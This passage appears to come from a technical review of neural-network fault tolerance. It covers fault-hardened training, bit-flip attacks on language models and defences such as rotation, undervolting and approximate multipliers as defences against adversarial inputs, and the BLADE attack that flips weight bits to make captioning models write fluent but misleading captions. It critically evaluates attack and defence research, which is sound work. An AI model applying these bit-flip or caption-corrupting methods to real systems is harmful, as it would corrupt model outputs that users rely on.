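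The faults affected only the matrix products in the attention and feed-forward layers, which make up over 99% of the arithmetic in large models. The embeddings, normalisation, nonlinear functions and output layer had no faults. McCourt and colleagues trained models in 16 sizes, from 7.9 million to 930 million parameters, on web text. The whole project took 40,000 GPU-hours.

Retained capacity measures a hardened model against models trained and run without faults. If a hardened model has *N* parameters and matches the loss of a fault-free model with *η* parameters, its retained capacity is *η*/*N*. For example, a hardened model with 800 million parameters that matches the loss of a fault-free one with 400 million has a retained capacity of 0.5.

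As the models grew, retained capacity first fell and then rose again beyond a certain size. Ignoring a term too small to measure at these sizes, the fitted curve is

ln(*η*/*N*) = −*c*₀ − *c*₁*n* + *c*₂*n*², where *n* = ln(*N* / 40 million).

The coefficients depend on *p*, and the last term produces the recovery. McCourt and colleagues take this recovery as a sign that the models learn something like an efficient error-correcting code, in which a fixed fraction of the parameters is enough for protection. If the models instead stored more and more copies of the same information, retained capacity should keep falling.

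The curve can't hold at all sizes, because a faulty model would eventually outperform a fault-free one of the same size. Fault tolerance beyond the tested sizes depends largely on whether faults raise the lowest loss that any model can reach. The experiments were too small to determine this, and the fits assume the same lowest loss for every fault rate. If faults raise that loss, retained capacity could still collapse to zero in larger models. McCourt and colleagues therefore present lasting fault tolerance as a conjecture. They estimate that testing it would take about 100 million GPU-hours, 2,500 times as many as they used.

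Hardened models also need more training text to reach the same performance, by a factor that grows with both the fault rate and the length of training. Retained capacity doesn't account for this extra text because it assumes unlimited training data. The energy savings are still hypothetical because the faulty hardware was simulated.

### Low precision, sparsity, bounded activations and shallow networks

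In *From Arithmetic to Logic*, Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) argue that networks with low precision, sparse connections, bounded activations and few layers resist bit flips better, regardless of what they have learned. They calculate the expected squared error in the output when each parameter bit flips independently with probability *p*. They acknowledge that real faults can be correlated, which would add terms to their formulas.

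For integers with *B* bits, the main part of the expected squared error is

*p*(1 − *p*) × (4^*B* − 1)/3 × (the sum of the squared inputs).

INT4 loses its apparent advantage over INT8 once the size of the integer steps is taken into account. The middle factor is 21,845 for INT8 and 85 for INT4, a ratio of 257, but it measures the error in integer steps, and INT4 needs much larger steps to cover the same range of weights. If the largest weight is 0.508, the scale is 0.004 for INT8 and about 0.073 for INT4. Multiplying the middle factor by the square of the scale gives 0.35 for INT8 and 0.45 for INT4. The argument for integers over floating point is much stronger, because integers have no exponent bits.

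In experiments on small networks, floating-point models collapsed at a bit error rate of about 10^−5, while networks with one-bit weights remained usable up to about 10^−3. The integer networks also tolerated much higher error rates than the floating-point ones.

The case for narrow layers is harder to judge. On handwritten digits, a network with 1,024 hidden neurons lost nearly 40% of its accuracy at *p* = 10^−5, while one with 64 remained robust. Bacellar and colleagues explain this with an error term that grows with the square of the number of inputs. But that term also contains *p*², so at this error rate it should be only about 1% of the main term. A simpler explanation is that the larger network receives more flips. With 784 inputs and 32-bit weights, it receives about 260 flips per trial, about eight of them in top exponent bits. The smaller one receives about 16, with an average of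 one in a top exponent bit every two trials. The evidence for sparsity is better because that experiment compared networks of equal storage size. Networks with at least 90% of their connections removed were more robust than dense ones.

Bounded activations helped as expected. The common ReLU function passes on a positive error of any size, whereas a step function can only turn one output value into the other. Extra layers made the tested networks less robust, but the theory doesn't say that depth always does harm. If each layer multiplies the incoming squared error by *g* and adds *ν* of its own, the error after *L* layers is

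*ν* × (1 + *g* + *g*² + … + *g*^(*L* − 1)).

With six layers, this is about 18*ν* for *g* = 1.44 but only 2.6*ν* for *g* = 0.64. Adding layers to a network with *g* = 0.64 hardly increases the error.

Bacellar and colleagues take these principles furthest in networks made of lookup tables. Each table takes a few yes-or-no inputs and stores one output bit for every combination. A table with six inputs has 64 combinations, and a flipped bit affects only one of them. These networks lost only about 2% of their accuracy when 10% of all bits were flipped, while the accuracy of conventional image networks collapsed at 1%. The tasks were small, such as recognising digits and spoken keywords, and the paper notes that nobody has yet shown that lookup tables alone can replace large language models.

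The results of McCourt and colleagues, whose larger models were both wider and deeper, don't necessarily contradict the preference for small networks. Their models had trained with faults that removed values but never increased them. Although size can be a weakness in an ordinary network, it can give a hardened one more room for redundancy.

### Faults that the training did not include

Training on one set of faults doesn't make a network safe against others. McCourt and colleagues tested 50-million-parameter models at fault rates different from those in training. The hardened models lost almost no capacity until the fault rate exceeded the one used in training. Models trained without faults got worse as soon as any faults appeared, and at high enough rates, training them on more text made them worse. Limits on weights also work only up to a certain fault rate. At a bit error rate of 10^−4,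 ten times the rate in the table, the ResNet-18 of Fuengfusin and Tamukoh lost more than half its accuracy even with tanh.

The location of the faults used in training also matters. Some earlier researchers measured which memory cells failed on a particular chip and trained a network on exactly that pattern. Stutz and colleagues found that such networks did not tolerate the faults on other chips or even at other voltages. Networks trained with faults at random positions did tolerate patterns measured on real chips. Transferring tolerance to another kind of fault is harder. Tolerating the loss of 20% of its blocks is not evidence that a model can tolerate a bit error rate of 20%, because bit flips can enlarge weights and persist in memory.

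Bit flips chosen by search are a harder test. In *Rotated Robustness*, progressive bit search pushed eight undefended language models past a perplexity of 100 with 2 to 18 flips. When the search was rerun from scratch on the rotated models, using their own weights and gradients, it needed 79 flips to push OPT-125M past that threshold and 99 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The other six models stayed below it for all 100 flips. These results may somewhat overstate how well the defence protects the smaller models, because the paper used the same type of attack to choose how much mixing they needed. After 50 flips, SmolLM2-360M had a perplexity of about 1,350 with less mixing and 11 at the chosen setting.

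An attacker who knows the defence can design an attack to get around it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Stutz and colleagues describe a defence based on one-bit weights that withstood the usual bit search but failed soon afterwards against a version of the search aimed at specific wrong answers. An attacker who knows the checksum used by another defence, RADAR, can flip a second bit to cancel the first flip's effect on the checksum, so a catastrophic one-bit fault takes only two flips to reproduce.

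For rotation, the paper calculated that an informed attacker would have to change 1,906 bits in OPT-125M and 12,197 in Llama-2-7B to recreate a known one-bit fault. These figures overstate the protection, because an attacker doesn't need to recreate that fault. In OPT-125M, the ordinary search had already caused a failure with 79 bit flips, about 24 times fewer. The paper says that its counts are not a lower bound on other attacks.

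All these attacks could change only the INT8 weights of the linear layers, not the embeddings, the normalisation parameters, the scale factors or the data that the rotation needs. In a layer with a million INT8 weights, a single 32-bit scale makes up about one in 250,000 bits, so random flips seldom hit it. But an attacker would target it first, since one flip in a shared scale changes every weight that uses it.

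## Adversarial robustness: computing errors as a defence against manipulated inputs

Hardening protects a network whose stored values or calculations go wrong. With an adversarial example, the network computes exactly as designed, and the damage is in the input. An attacker takes an input *x* that the network classifies correctly and searches for an altered version *x*′ such that

distance(*x*, *x*′) ≤ ε and the network's label for *x*′ is wrong.

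Researchers usually measure the distance between two images in one of three ways. L0 counts the pixels that differ, L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under every alteration within the limit ε. Nobody can try every alteration, so experimenters report accuracy under particular attacks. That figure can only overstate the robust accuracy, as with searches for damaging bits.

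### Tolerance to faults without tolerance to attacks

A simple linear classifier shows how much the two kinds of robustness can differ. It multiplies each of 1,000 pixel values between 0 and 1 by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the products. It outputs "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" otherwise. For one photograph of a cat, the total is 0.5.

In INT8, flipping a sign bit changes one of these weights by about 0.0101, so the score changes by at most 0.0101. Changing the label would take at least 50 flips. But an attacker who can alter the photograph lowers every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.06 and raises every other pixel by 0.06. Each pixel then takes 0.0006 off the score, and together they take off 0.6. In general, an L∞ alteration of ε can change a linear score by up to

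ε × (the sum of the absolute weights).

Another classifier uses only one pixel, with a value of 0.5 and a weight of 1, stored as the integer 127. The same alteration barely affects it, but flipping the weight's sign bit turns 127 into −1 and changes the label.

| Classifier | Normal score | Score after the worst single bit flip | Score after altering pixels by 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 small weights | 0.5 | at least 0.49 | −0.1 |
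| One large weight | 0.5 | −0.004 | 0.44 |

### Why errors might spoil an attack

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which indicates how to change each pixel to increase the network's error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and keeps the total change within a set limit. The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) and DeepFool look for the smallest change that fools the network, so their images often lie just on the wrong side of the boundary between two labels.

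Suppose such an attack leaves "dog" ahead of "cat" by 0.1, while the correct label leads by 0.7 on an ordinary photograph. If computing errors shift this difference by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3, they restore "cat" in about 37% of runs on the altered photograph and cause a wrong label in only about 1% on the ordinary one.

An attacker who expects the errors can keep altering the photograph until "dog" leads by 0.7, and the network will then give the wrong label in 99% of runs. Whether the defence works therefore depends on how much larger the alteration has to be and whether it still fits within ε.

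### Undervolting

Undervolting means running a chip slightly below its safe voltage, which delays signals and corrupts some bits. In *Using Undervolting as an on-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, Majumdar, Samavatian and colleagues (2021) proposed using these errors to defend against manipulated images. Their correction scheme runs the network once at low voltage and uses the result. Their detection scheme runs it at both low and normal voltage and flags the image if the two labels differ. Correction cut energy use by about 30%, while detection raised it by about 70%.

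The tests used VGG16 on ImageNet and DenseNet on CIFAR-10, with 100 altered images per attack. The attacker knew the architecture and weights but, in the main tests, ignored the defence. Detection caught 90% of altered images on average for VGG16 and 77% for DenseNet. Correction restored the right label for 50% to 55%.

These rates come from injected faults. When Majumdar and colleagues undervolted a real board, a processor on the same supply line kept crashing, so they flipped bits in the accelerator's arithmetic units instead. They ran the main experiments in a software simulation, usually flipping half the bits of each affected value. The simulation closely matched the injections on the board, but this doesn't show that either resembles the errors caused by low voltage.

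The errors also reduced accuracy on unaltered images, so the researchers briefly retrained the networks with the errors switched on. They tried both ordinary fine-tuning and distillation, which trains on softened probabilities instead of a single correct label. For VGG16, the table shows the share of altered images detected, then the share corrected.

| Images | Errors only | With fine-tuning | With distillation |
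|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, handled correctly | 77.4% | 93.0% | 89.9% |
| C&W (L2, least likely label) | 100% / 23% | 100% / 73% | 100% / 65% |
| DeepFool | 85% / 17% | 58% / 27% | 76% / 38% |
| FGSM | 59% / 4% | 53% / 5% | 70% / 10% |

FGSM, the crudest attack, was the hardest to correct. A high detection rate means little without the result for unaltered images. With single-bit errors and no retraining, detection reached at least 98% for nine of the ten attacks, but the network handled only 25.3% of unaltered images correctly. Even at the 89.9% shown in the table, only about 8% of alarms would be genuine if every mishandled image raised an alarm and one image in a hundred were adversarial.

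Majumdar and colleagues also tried two versions of the C&W attack that took the defence into account. The first added random noise to the model while building the image, and the second built the image on another device with its own pattern of errors. At an error rate of 0.2%, the defence detected 88% of images from the first attack and 81% from the second. At 2%, it detected all of them. Neither attack had access to the victim's device, and the description does not specify whether the attacker averaged over many error patterns.

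It is also unclear how random the errors would be. Majumdar and colleagues rely on errors recurring in the same parts of a chip, so that retraining can adapt to them. If errors recur in this way, an attacker who could query the chip would face an altered network that hardly changes from run to run. Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh (2021) argue in *Stochastic-HMDs* that the errors do vary in practice, because they depend on the numbers in the calculation, the circuit's previous results and the temperature.

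Islam and colleagues used this variation to protect a small network that recognises malware from the instructions a program executes. Their attacker can only query the detector, so it trains a copy on the detector's outputs and designs malware to evade the copy. Without errors, the copy agreed with the detector on 99.1% of programs. At a simulated fault rate of 0.1, agreement fell to 75.5%, and the detector lost about two percentage points of accuracy. However, evasive malware succeeded more often as the fault rate rose, which Islam and colleagues attribute to high fault rates damaging the detector itself.

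On a real Intel processor, one fault occurred per billion multiplications at 107 millivolts below the normal voltage, and one per 100,000 at 115 millivolts below. Lowering the voltage too far crashed the system. If the simulated rate also counts faults per operation, it was 10,000 times the highest rate listed for the real processor.

### Defensive approximation

Approximate circuits save energy by using simpler logic that sometimes gives a wrong result. Unlike undervolted circuits, they make the same error every time they receive the same numbers. *Defensive Approximation* (Guesmi, Baklouti and colleagues, 2020) used an approximate circuit to multiply the fractions in a 32-bit floating-point multiplier.

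An exact adder takes two bits *A* and *B* and a carry bit *C*, and outputs their sum. The approximate adder copies *A* to its carry output, which counts double, and *B* to its sum output. Its error is

(2*A* + *B*) − (*A* + *B* + *C*) = *A* − *C*.

The error therefore depends on the data. For numbers between −1 and 1, the complete multiplier's product was too large in magnitude 96% of the time.

Guesmi and colleagues used this multiplier in the convolutional layers of two trained networks without retraining them. LeNet-5's accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 97.93% to 97.67%, and AlexNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 81% to 80%. They then tried eight attacks, and the table gives the range of success rates.

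| What the attacker knows | Network | Success on exact hardware | Success on approximate hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact network, but not that the hardware is approximate | LeNet-5 | 100% | 1–28% |
| The exact network, but not that the hardware is approximate | AlexNet | 100% | 12–38% |
| Only the answers to queries, used to train a copy | LeNet-5 | 100% | 0–27% |

An attacker with full access to the approximate network is a much harder test of the defence. Guesmi and colleagues had to emulate the multiplier in software, and a single adversarial example took five to six days, so they ran only C&W and DeepFool on a few images. Compared with attacks on the exact network, the average L2 distance rose by 1.23 for C&W and 5.12 for DeepFool. They don't report robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation limit for this attacker, and there may be smaller alterations that these two attacks didn't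 find.

They attribute the protection partly to higher confidence. The top label's probability exceeded the runner-up's by more than 0.8 on 74.5% of images with the approximate multiplier, but on less than 20% with the exact one. Higher confidence need not mean greater robustness, though. If a two-class network triples its scores, a lead of 1 becomes a lead of 3 and the top label's probability rises from 73% to 95%. The boundary between the labels stays where it was, so the same alterations still work. Large leads also push the gradient towards zero, which can make a gradient-based attack fail even though the boundary hasn't moved.

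### Approximate hardware that made attacks worse

In *Is Approximation Universally Defensive Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks?*, Siddique and Hoque (2021) tested LeNet-5 and AlexNet with a range of 8-bit approximate multipliers. They generated all the adversarial examples on exact networks, so their attacker knew no more than the first attacker in the table above. They report that one attack on LeNet-5 reduced the accuracy of an approximate version by 53% and that of the exact version by as little as 0.06%.

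The attack was contrast reduction, with an L2 limit of 1.5. The text attributes the 53% drop to a multiplier labelled M8, but the heat map shows it under M9, where accuracy falls 48 points, from 93% to 45%. The 53 points seem to be the gap between 45% and the exact network's 98%, which includes the five points M9 lost before the attack.

Contrast reduction doesn't use gradients, so M9 failed on a fairly ordinary change to the image. A plausible reason is that fading the image changes the numbers that reach the multiplier, and M9 handles the new ones badly. M9 also did worse under PGD with an L∞ limit of 0.05, where its accuracy fell by 23 points, compared with one point for the exact network.

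Other multipliers didn't cause this harm. With two of them, LeNet-5 performed similarly to the exact version under attack, and the approximate versions of AlexNet generally behaved much like the exact one. In a preliminary test, an approximate LeNet-5 did better than the exact one under PGD and worse under contrast reduction. Approximation therefore doesn't always protect a network, but how well the multiplier of Guesmi and colleagues works remains open because it wasn't among those tested.

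Results on larger networks are also mixed. In *Exploring DNN Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks Using Approximate Multipliers*, Askarizadeh, Farahmand and colleagues (2024) tested six multipliers in LeNet-5, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 against FGSM, PGD and a similar iterative attack. They describe the attacks as white-box, which means the attacker has full access to the network. In ResNet-50, robust accuracy rose by 10 points at best. At worst it fell by 30 points, with a multiplier that uses only three of each number's eight bits.

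Each gain for LeNet-5 was 1.5625 percentage points, or exactly 1/64, so the test set probably had 64 images and each gain came from a single image. Picking the largest gains from many combinations of multiplier, attack and limit also favours differences that arose by chance.

### How noisy gradients hide a weakness

A defence can stop gradient-based attacks by making the gradient useless, even if adversarial examples are as common as before. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call this obfuscated gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Randomness in the network produces what they call stochastic gradients, which differ from one run to the next. Operations without a usable derivative produce shattered gradients. Undervolting could cause stochastic gradients, and a multiplier built from altered logic gates could cause shattered ones.

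The classifier with 1,000 small weights shows how averaging restores an attack. The gradient of its score with respect to each pixel is that pixel's weight, 0.01 or −0.01. Suppose computing errors add random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.03 to each measured gradient. The attacker measures the gradient *k* times and averages the results, which reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.03/√*k*. The attacker then moves each pixel by 0.06 in the direction the average indicates.

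| Measurements averaged | Pixels moved the right way | Expected score after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 0.34 |
| 10 | 85% | 0.08 |
| 100 | 99.96% | −0.10 |

With one measurement, many of the changes cancel and the label stays "cat", but with 100 measurements the attack works almost as well as it would without noise. The classifier is equally vulnerable in all three cases.

Athalye and colleagues used this method against stochastic activation pruning, a defence that closely resembles fault injection because it randomly sets activations to zero. Its developers had tested it with a single-step attack that used one noisy gradient. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every step of a longer attack, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at an L∞ limit of 0.031. Accuracy was still below 10% when an attack counted only if it succeeded in all ten runs.

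To get around shattered gradients, the attacker runs the real network forwards but uses a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Against an approximate multiplier, the natural approximation is exact multiplication. Seven of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined relied on obfuscated gradients, and their attacks broke six of these completely and the other partially.

Poor transfer can be just as misleading, because the approximate network may have just as many adversarial examples of its own. C&W looks for the smallest alteration that fools the exact network, so even a slight shift in the boundary can stop the altered image from working. This may be why only 1% of its images fooled the approximate LeNet-5, a result that shows the two networks have different boundaries.

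Even an attack that averages gradients can be too weak. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) studied a defence that applies random changes, such as blurring and rotation, to each image before classifying it. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the defence's accuracy was 89.04% without an attack and 70.79% under the usual averaging attack. Their stronger attack reduced it to 6.34%.

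This attack averages the network's scores before computing the loss, which makes the gradients less noisy. It also gives more weight to gradients that pass through shortcut connections and combines several running averages of past steps. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks designed for networks without randomness, left accuracy at 85.46%, so using it alone would have made a nearly defenceless network look robust.

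### What a fair evaluation requires

Athalye and colleagues ask for a precise claim, such as a certain accuracy at an L∞ limit of 0.031 against an attacker with full access. For undervolting, that attacker should know how errors are distributed on the chip but not which errors will occur in the next run. In their view, raising the time for an attack from one second to ten doesn't make a defence more robust. The same reasoning applies to the five to six days in the tests of defensive approximation, and an attacker with the real chip wouldn't need the slow emulation used in those tests.

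The attack has to target the defended network directly. For undervolting, the attacker has to average gradients over many error patterns, adding patterns until the attack stops improving. For an approximate multiplier, the attacker has to try several substitute gradients, because a poor substitute can make a defence look better than it is. Sitawarin and colleagues found this with an earlier random-transformation defence, which kept 52.32% accuracy when the attacker approximated most gradients and 25.24% when the attacker used exact gradients wherever they existed.

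Testers should also run attacks that need only the final label. Guesmi and colleagues included two, but ran them on the exact network or a trained copy and then transferred the images. An attacker could run such attacks directly on the approximate chip, because they need no gradient.

Several results suggest that a gradient-based attack isn't working properly. For example, a single step may succeed more often than many steps, random search may find adversarial examples that the attack missed, or a much larger limit on the change to the image may barely increase the attack's success. With no limit, every attack should succeed, because the attacker could replace the image entirely. Passing these checks doesn't prove robustness, but failing one means the reported accuracy is probably too high.

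Testers should also count an image as safe only if no attack fools the network on it. If two attacks each fool the network on a different half of the test images, accuracy is 50% under either one, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image can fool it on all of them. For a detector like that of Majumdar and colleagues, an attack succeeds when both runs give the same wrong label, so a fair test would search for images that cause this.

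On CIFAR-10, the random transformations gave less protection than an established defence, training on adversarial examples. Under the strongest attack that Sitawarin and colleagues tried, the network using random transformations kept 29.91% accuracy, while the adversarially trained network kept 45.30%. The two had similar accuracy on unaltered images.

### Does training for one kind of robustness help the other?

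Adversarial training works like training against the worst bit flips, except that at each step the program searches for damaging changes to the inputs instead of the weights.

In *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings*, Duddu, Pillai and colleagues (2019) tested whether adversarially trained networks tolerate faults. They used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises the network for giving different outputs for an ordinary image and an altered version of it. To simulate faults, they set randomly chosen parameters to zero. As the share of zeroed parameters rose from 50% to 90%, the adversarially trained network lost 26.93% accuracy, while a network trained with Tikhonov regularisation, which discourages large weights, lost 1.14%.

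Duddu and colleagues conclude that adversarial robustness lowers fault tolerance. But their fault experiment had no ordinary network for comparison, so the difference may come from the regularisation. A strongly regularised network may have many weights near zero, so it loses little when a fault sets them to zero. Tolerance of zeroed weights is also weak evidence of tolerance of bit flips.

Most of their other evidence is indirect. They use the gap between training and test accuracy to measure fault tolerance, on the grounds that networks which generalise well also tend to tolerate faults. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 17.22 points with adversarial training and 9.26 with ordinary training. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, the corresponding gaps were 8.83 and 8.60 points for one type of network and 8.86 and 8.01 for another, so even by this measure adversarial training made little difference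 there.

The retraining in the undervolting study is a form of fault-aware training, so it is relevant to the opposite question of whether such training improves adversarial robustness. In VGG16, it raised the share of C&W images that the network corrected from 23% to 73%. It also made labels more stable in general, so detection of DeepFool images fell from 85% to 58%. The improved correction is hard to interpret, because the attacks targeted the original network and retraining had changed its weights. To answer the question, experimenters would have to attack the retrained network directly and compare it with one that received the same extra training without errors.

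## Semantic sensitivity: bit flips that change what a caption says

A fault in a classifier can only change a label or its confidence score. In a model that writes sentences, a fault may produce gibberish, reword a sentence harmlessly, or cause semantic drift, in which the meaning changes but the sentence stays grammatical and fluent. A model's semantic sensitivity is how readily its output drifts under a given disturbance.

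### How BLADE searches for bits

Haider and colleagues studied semantic drift in image captions with BLADE, published in December 2025. They hypothesized that a model's own gradients can predict which bit flips will change a caption's meaning most while leaving its grammar intact. They tested three captioning models, BLIP-base (223 million parameters) and two versions of BLIP-2 (2.7 billion and 6.7 billion), on 100 images from Flickr8k and 100 from COCO. All the attacked weights were in INT8, and in the main experiments they flipped bits only in the last two cross-attention layers, which pass information from the image towards the text.

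BLADE looks for flips that increase

*J* = *d* − λ × log(perplexity).

Here *d* is the semantic distance between the model's caption and one human-written caption from the dataset. A small language model called Sentence-BERT turns each caption into a list of numbers, and *d* is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists. A second language model, DistilGPT2, calculates the perplexity, which is high for clumsy or garbled text. The constant λ, normally 0.005, sets the weight of this fluency penalty.

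Suppose a caption has a distance of 0.10 and a perplexity of 60. Then *J* is 0.10 − 0.005 × 4.09 = 0.080. If a flip raises the distance to 0.35 and the perplexity to 90, *J* rises to 0.328, so BLADE would keep the flip.

BLADE starts the search for each image with a fresh copy of the model. The model writes a caption, and BLADE calculates how the probability of that caption depends on each weight. It takes the 5,000 weights with the largest gradients and ranks their bits by the first-order sensitivity score. It then tries up to 100 of the top-ranked flips, has the model write a new caption with each and measures *J*. BLADE keeps the flips that raised *J* if they also produce a better caption when combined, and otherwise reverses them. It repeats this for up to ten rounds and stops early once the distance reaches 0.4 with a perplexity of at most 300.

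In one published example, BLADE's flips change a caption's correct "two people sitting on a bench" to "a man sitting on a bench". In two others, a "wall" becomes a "ledge" and a caption gains the words "in his lap". *Not All Errors Are Equal* describes how one corrupted token makes everything after it drift, because each new token depends on the earlier ones. This dependence is also a likely reason such captions stay fluent. If a flip turns the first words into "a man", an otherwise intact model continues with words that fit "a man".

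### The score and the main results

GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, judged the results. It received the image, the original caption and the altered one, and gave several ratings from 0 to 100. The final score is

0.5 × max(0, *F*₀ − *F*₁) + 0.3 × *M* + 0.2 × *S* × (50 + *R*) / 100.

*F*₀ and *F*₁ measure how faithful the original and altered captions are to the image. *M* measures how much the altered caption misleads about the image, *S* how subtle the change is, and *R* how much believing the altered caption might harm someone. A caption scores zero if it is unchanged, ungrammatical, nonsensical or self-contradictory, or if its form differs too much from the original.

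Haider and colleagues abbreviate this "attack success rating" as ASR. In most of the literature on attacks, ASR means the percentage of attacks that succeed, but a score of 17 here doesn't mean that 17% of attacks succeeded.

They compared BLADE with random flips and with two searches, AttentionBreaker and progressive bit search, designed only to increase the model's loss. The table gives average scores over 100 images.

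| Method | BLIP-2 (2.7B), Flickr8k, 1 flip | 100 flips | BLIP-2 (6.7B), COCO, 1 flip | 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLADE | 17.38 | 15.68 | 17.43 | 19.09 |
| Random flips | 10.79 | 10.30 | 13.16 | 13.32 |
| Progressive bit search | 6.99 | 7.74 | 14.97 | 9.24 |
| AttentionBreaker | 7.33 | 4.49 | 3.52 | 5.05 |

BLADE scored highest at all eleven flip budgets in both tests. Progressive bit search distorted the judge's image-based rating far more, but many of its captions were repetitive or nonsensical and scored zero. AttentionBreaker left about three quarters of the captions unchanged.

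### What earns points

A caption can score above zero even if its meaning doesn't drift. Suppose a fault changes "a man sitting on a bench" to "a man seated on a bench", and the judge gives it a subtlety of 95, a risk of 10 and no misdirection. The first two terms of the score are zero, but the third is 0.2 × 95 × 60 / 100 = 11.4. A fault that only reworded every caption this harmlessly would therefore score higher than random flips did on Flickr8k (10.79).

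The misdirection rating also counts mistakes the captioning model made before any fault. On BLIP-base, AttentionBreaker left 86% of the Flickr8k captions unchanged, yet its average misdirection was 25.4, against 25.2 for BLADE. Most of AttentionBreaker's figure must come from errors the model makes without any fault. The formula adds 0.3 × *M* without subtracting the misdirection of the original caption, so an attack can score points for an old mistake by rewording a caption that was already wrong.

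Counting mistakes are also fairly common in undamaged models. *Automated Testing of Image Captioning Systems* (2022) gives an example of a model with no injected fault calling a single giraffe "a couple of giraffes". A caption with the wrong number of people is therefore not, by itself, a sign of a special kind of damage.

Because unchanged captions score zero, the average depends on both how often a method changes the caption and how highly the judge rates the changes. Haider and colleagues report each method's share of unchanged captions, which makes it possible to separate the two. The following table, calculated here from their published figures, divides each method's average score over the eleven flip budgets by the share of captions that changed.

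| Model and images | Captions changed, BLADE | Random | Average score, BLADE | Random | Score per changed caption, BLADE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (2.7B), Flickr8k | 73% | 47% | 17.1 | 10.8 | 23.2 | 22.9 |
| BLIP-2 (6.7B), COCO | 82% | 52% | 18.4 | 12.9 | 22.5 | 24.7 |
| BLIP-2 (6.7B), Flickr8k | 69% | 31% | 15.7 | 7.8 | 22.9 | 24.7 |
| BLIP-base, Flickr8k | 66% | 57% | 16.0 | 11.9 | 24.1 | 20.9 |

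BLADE's advantage over random flips comes mostly from changing more captions. Captions changed by BLADE scored about the same as those changed by random flips, or slightly lower, on the BLIP-2 models, and about three points higher on BLIP-base. If the judge gave unchanged captions a subtlety of 100, roughly 11 of the 23 points per changed caption seem to come from the subtlety term.

This calculation is limited because the two methods changed different sets of captions. Random flips may have changed only the captions that were easiest to change, while BLADE may also have changed harder ones. The figures also include changed captions that scored zero for bad grammar or form. With only 100 images per test and no published confidence intervals, differences of one or two points mean little. An attacker who wants to disturb as many captions as possible would also care about the overall average,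 where BLADE is clearly ahead. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that BLADE finds bits with an unusually strong effect on meaning.

### AI judges of drift

Haider and colleagues repeated the scoring with four other AI judges, using attacks on the 6.7-billion-parameter BLIP-2 with Flickr8k images. The table shows the average scores and the same calculation per changed caption, assuming all five judges rated the same captions.

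| Judge | Average score, BLADE | Random | Per changed caption, BLADE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.7 | 7.8 | 22.9 | 24.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.5 | 6.5 | 22.6 | 20.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.1 | 4.3 | 24.9 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.6 | 2.1 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 3.5 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.3 |

All five judges scored BLADE above random flips on average. Gemini also rated BLADE's changes much higher than the random ones, which is the paper's best evidence that BLADE's changes are more serious. The other four gave the two kinds of change similar scores. The two smallest judges gave scores several times lower than the rest, which Haider and colleagues attribute to their limited capacity. That may be right, but without human ratings it is hard to know which judge is most accurate.

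The instructions could also have biased the judges by labelling the second caption "adversarial", which identifies it as the one an attacker is supposed to have tampered with. A blind test would show the two captions unlabelled and in random order, and would include pairs in which both captions came from the unaltered model.

A judge also needs testing on captions whose correct rating is known. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this for models that score how well a caption fits an image. It paraphrases captions and, separately, substitutes a word that makes them false. A good scorer should give the paraphrase about the same score as the original and the false caption a lower one. Some models in the SigLIP family can score the false caption higher than the human one. The benchmark substitutes only single words from a small vocabulary, and its developers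 have yet to apply it to models that generate text, such as GPT-4o-mini. But the same two kinds of edit would have shown how many points each BLADE judge gives for a harmless rewording.

The meaning of "semantic drift" also varies between papers. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-4o to sort errors into categories, and its "semantic drift" category covers only captions that name the right kind of object but get its colour, count or action wrong. A caption that changed a dog into a cat would count as drift under BLADE's measure but not under this one, so drift rates from the two papers aren't comparable.

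### A missing run without flips

The scores for random flips hardly change between one flip and 100. This is odd, because if a single random flip changed 47% of captions and each further flip had the same independent chance, five flips would change about 96% (1 − 0.53⁵). The scores for form and subtlety also stay level. With DeepSeek as the judge, all seven average ratings for random flips were identical at every budget from one flip to 40, which suggests that the captions were mostly the same.

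Something other than the flips may have changed these captions. The original and final captions may have come from slightly different procedures, for example with different rounding of the weights or a different method of choosing words. Running the whole procedure with zero flips would show whether this happened, but Haider and colleagues report no such run. If that run changed about as many captions as random flips did, a score of around 10.8 on Flickr8k would be the baseline with no fault, and only the remaining six points or so of BLADE's score would come from its flips.

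Other studies of random faults make the flat scores look more unusual. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* found that abnormal runs were about four times as common with eight faults as with one, although those faults affected GPU instructions rather than stored weights.

Random flips in INT8 weights may have no noticeable effect. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Hundreds of random flips did no harm, while a few flips chosen by gradient could reduce the success rate to zero. A real robot succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts without faults, 16 of 20 with 100 emulated random flips and none with 100 emulated chosen flips. Comparison with the fault-free attempts shows that the random flips were harmless. This comparison is impossible for BLADE.

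Wang and colleagues used an even closer control when they compared bit selectors. They converted the attacked weights to INT8 and back without flipping any bits, and measured every effect against that version of the model.

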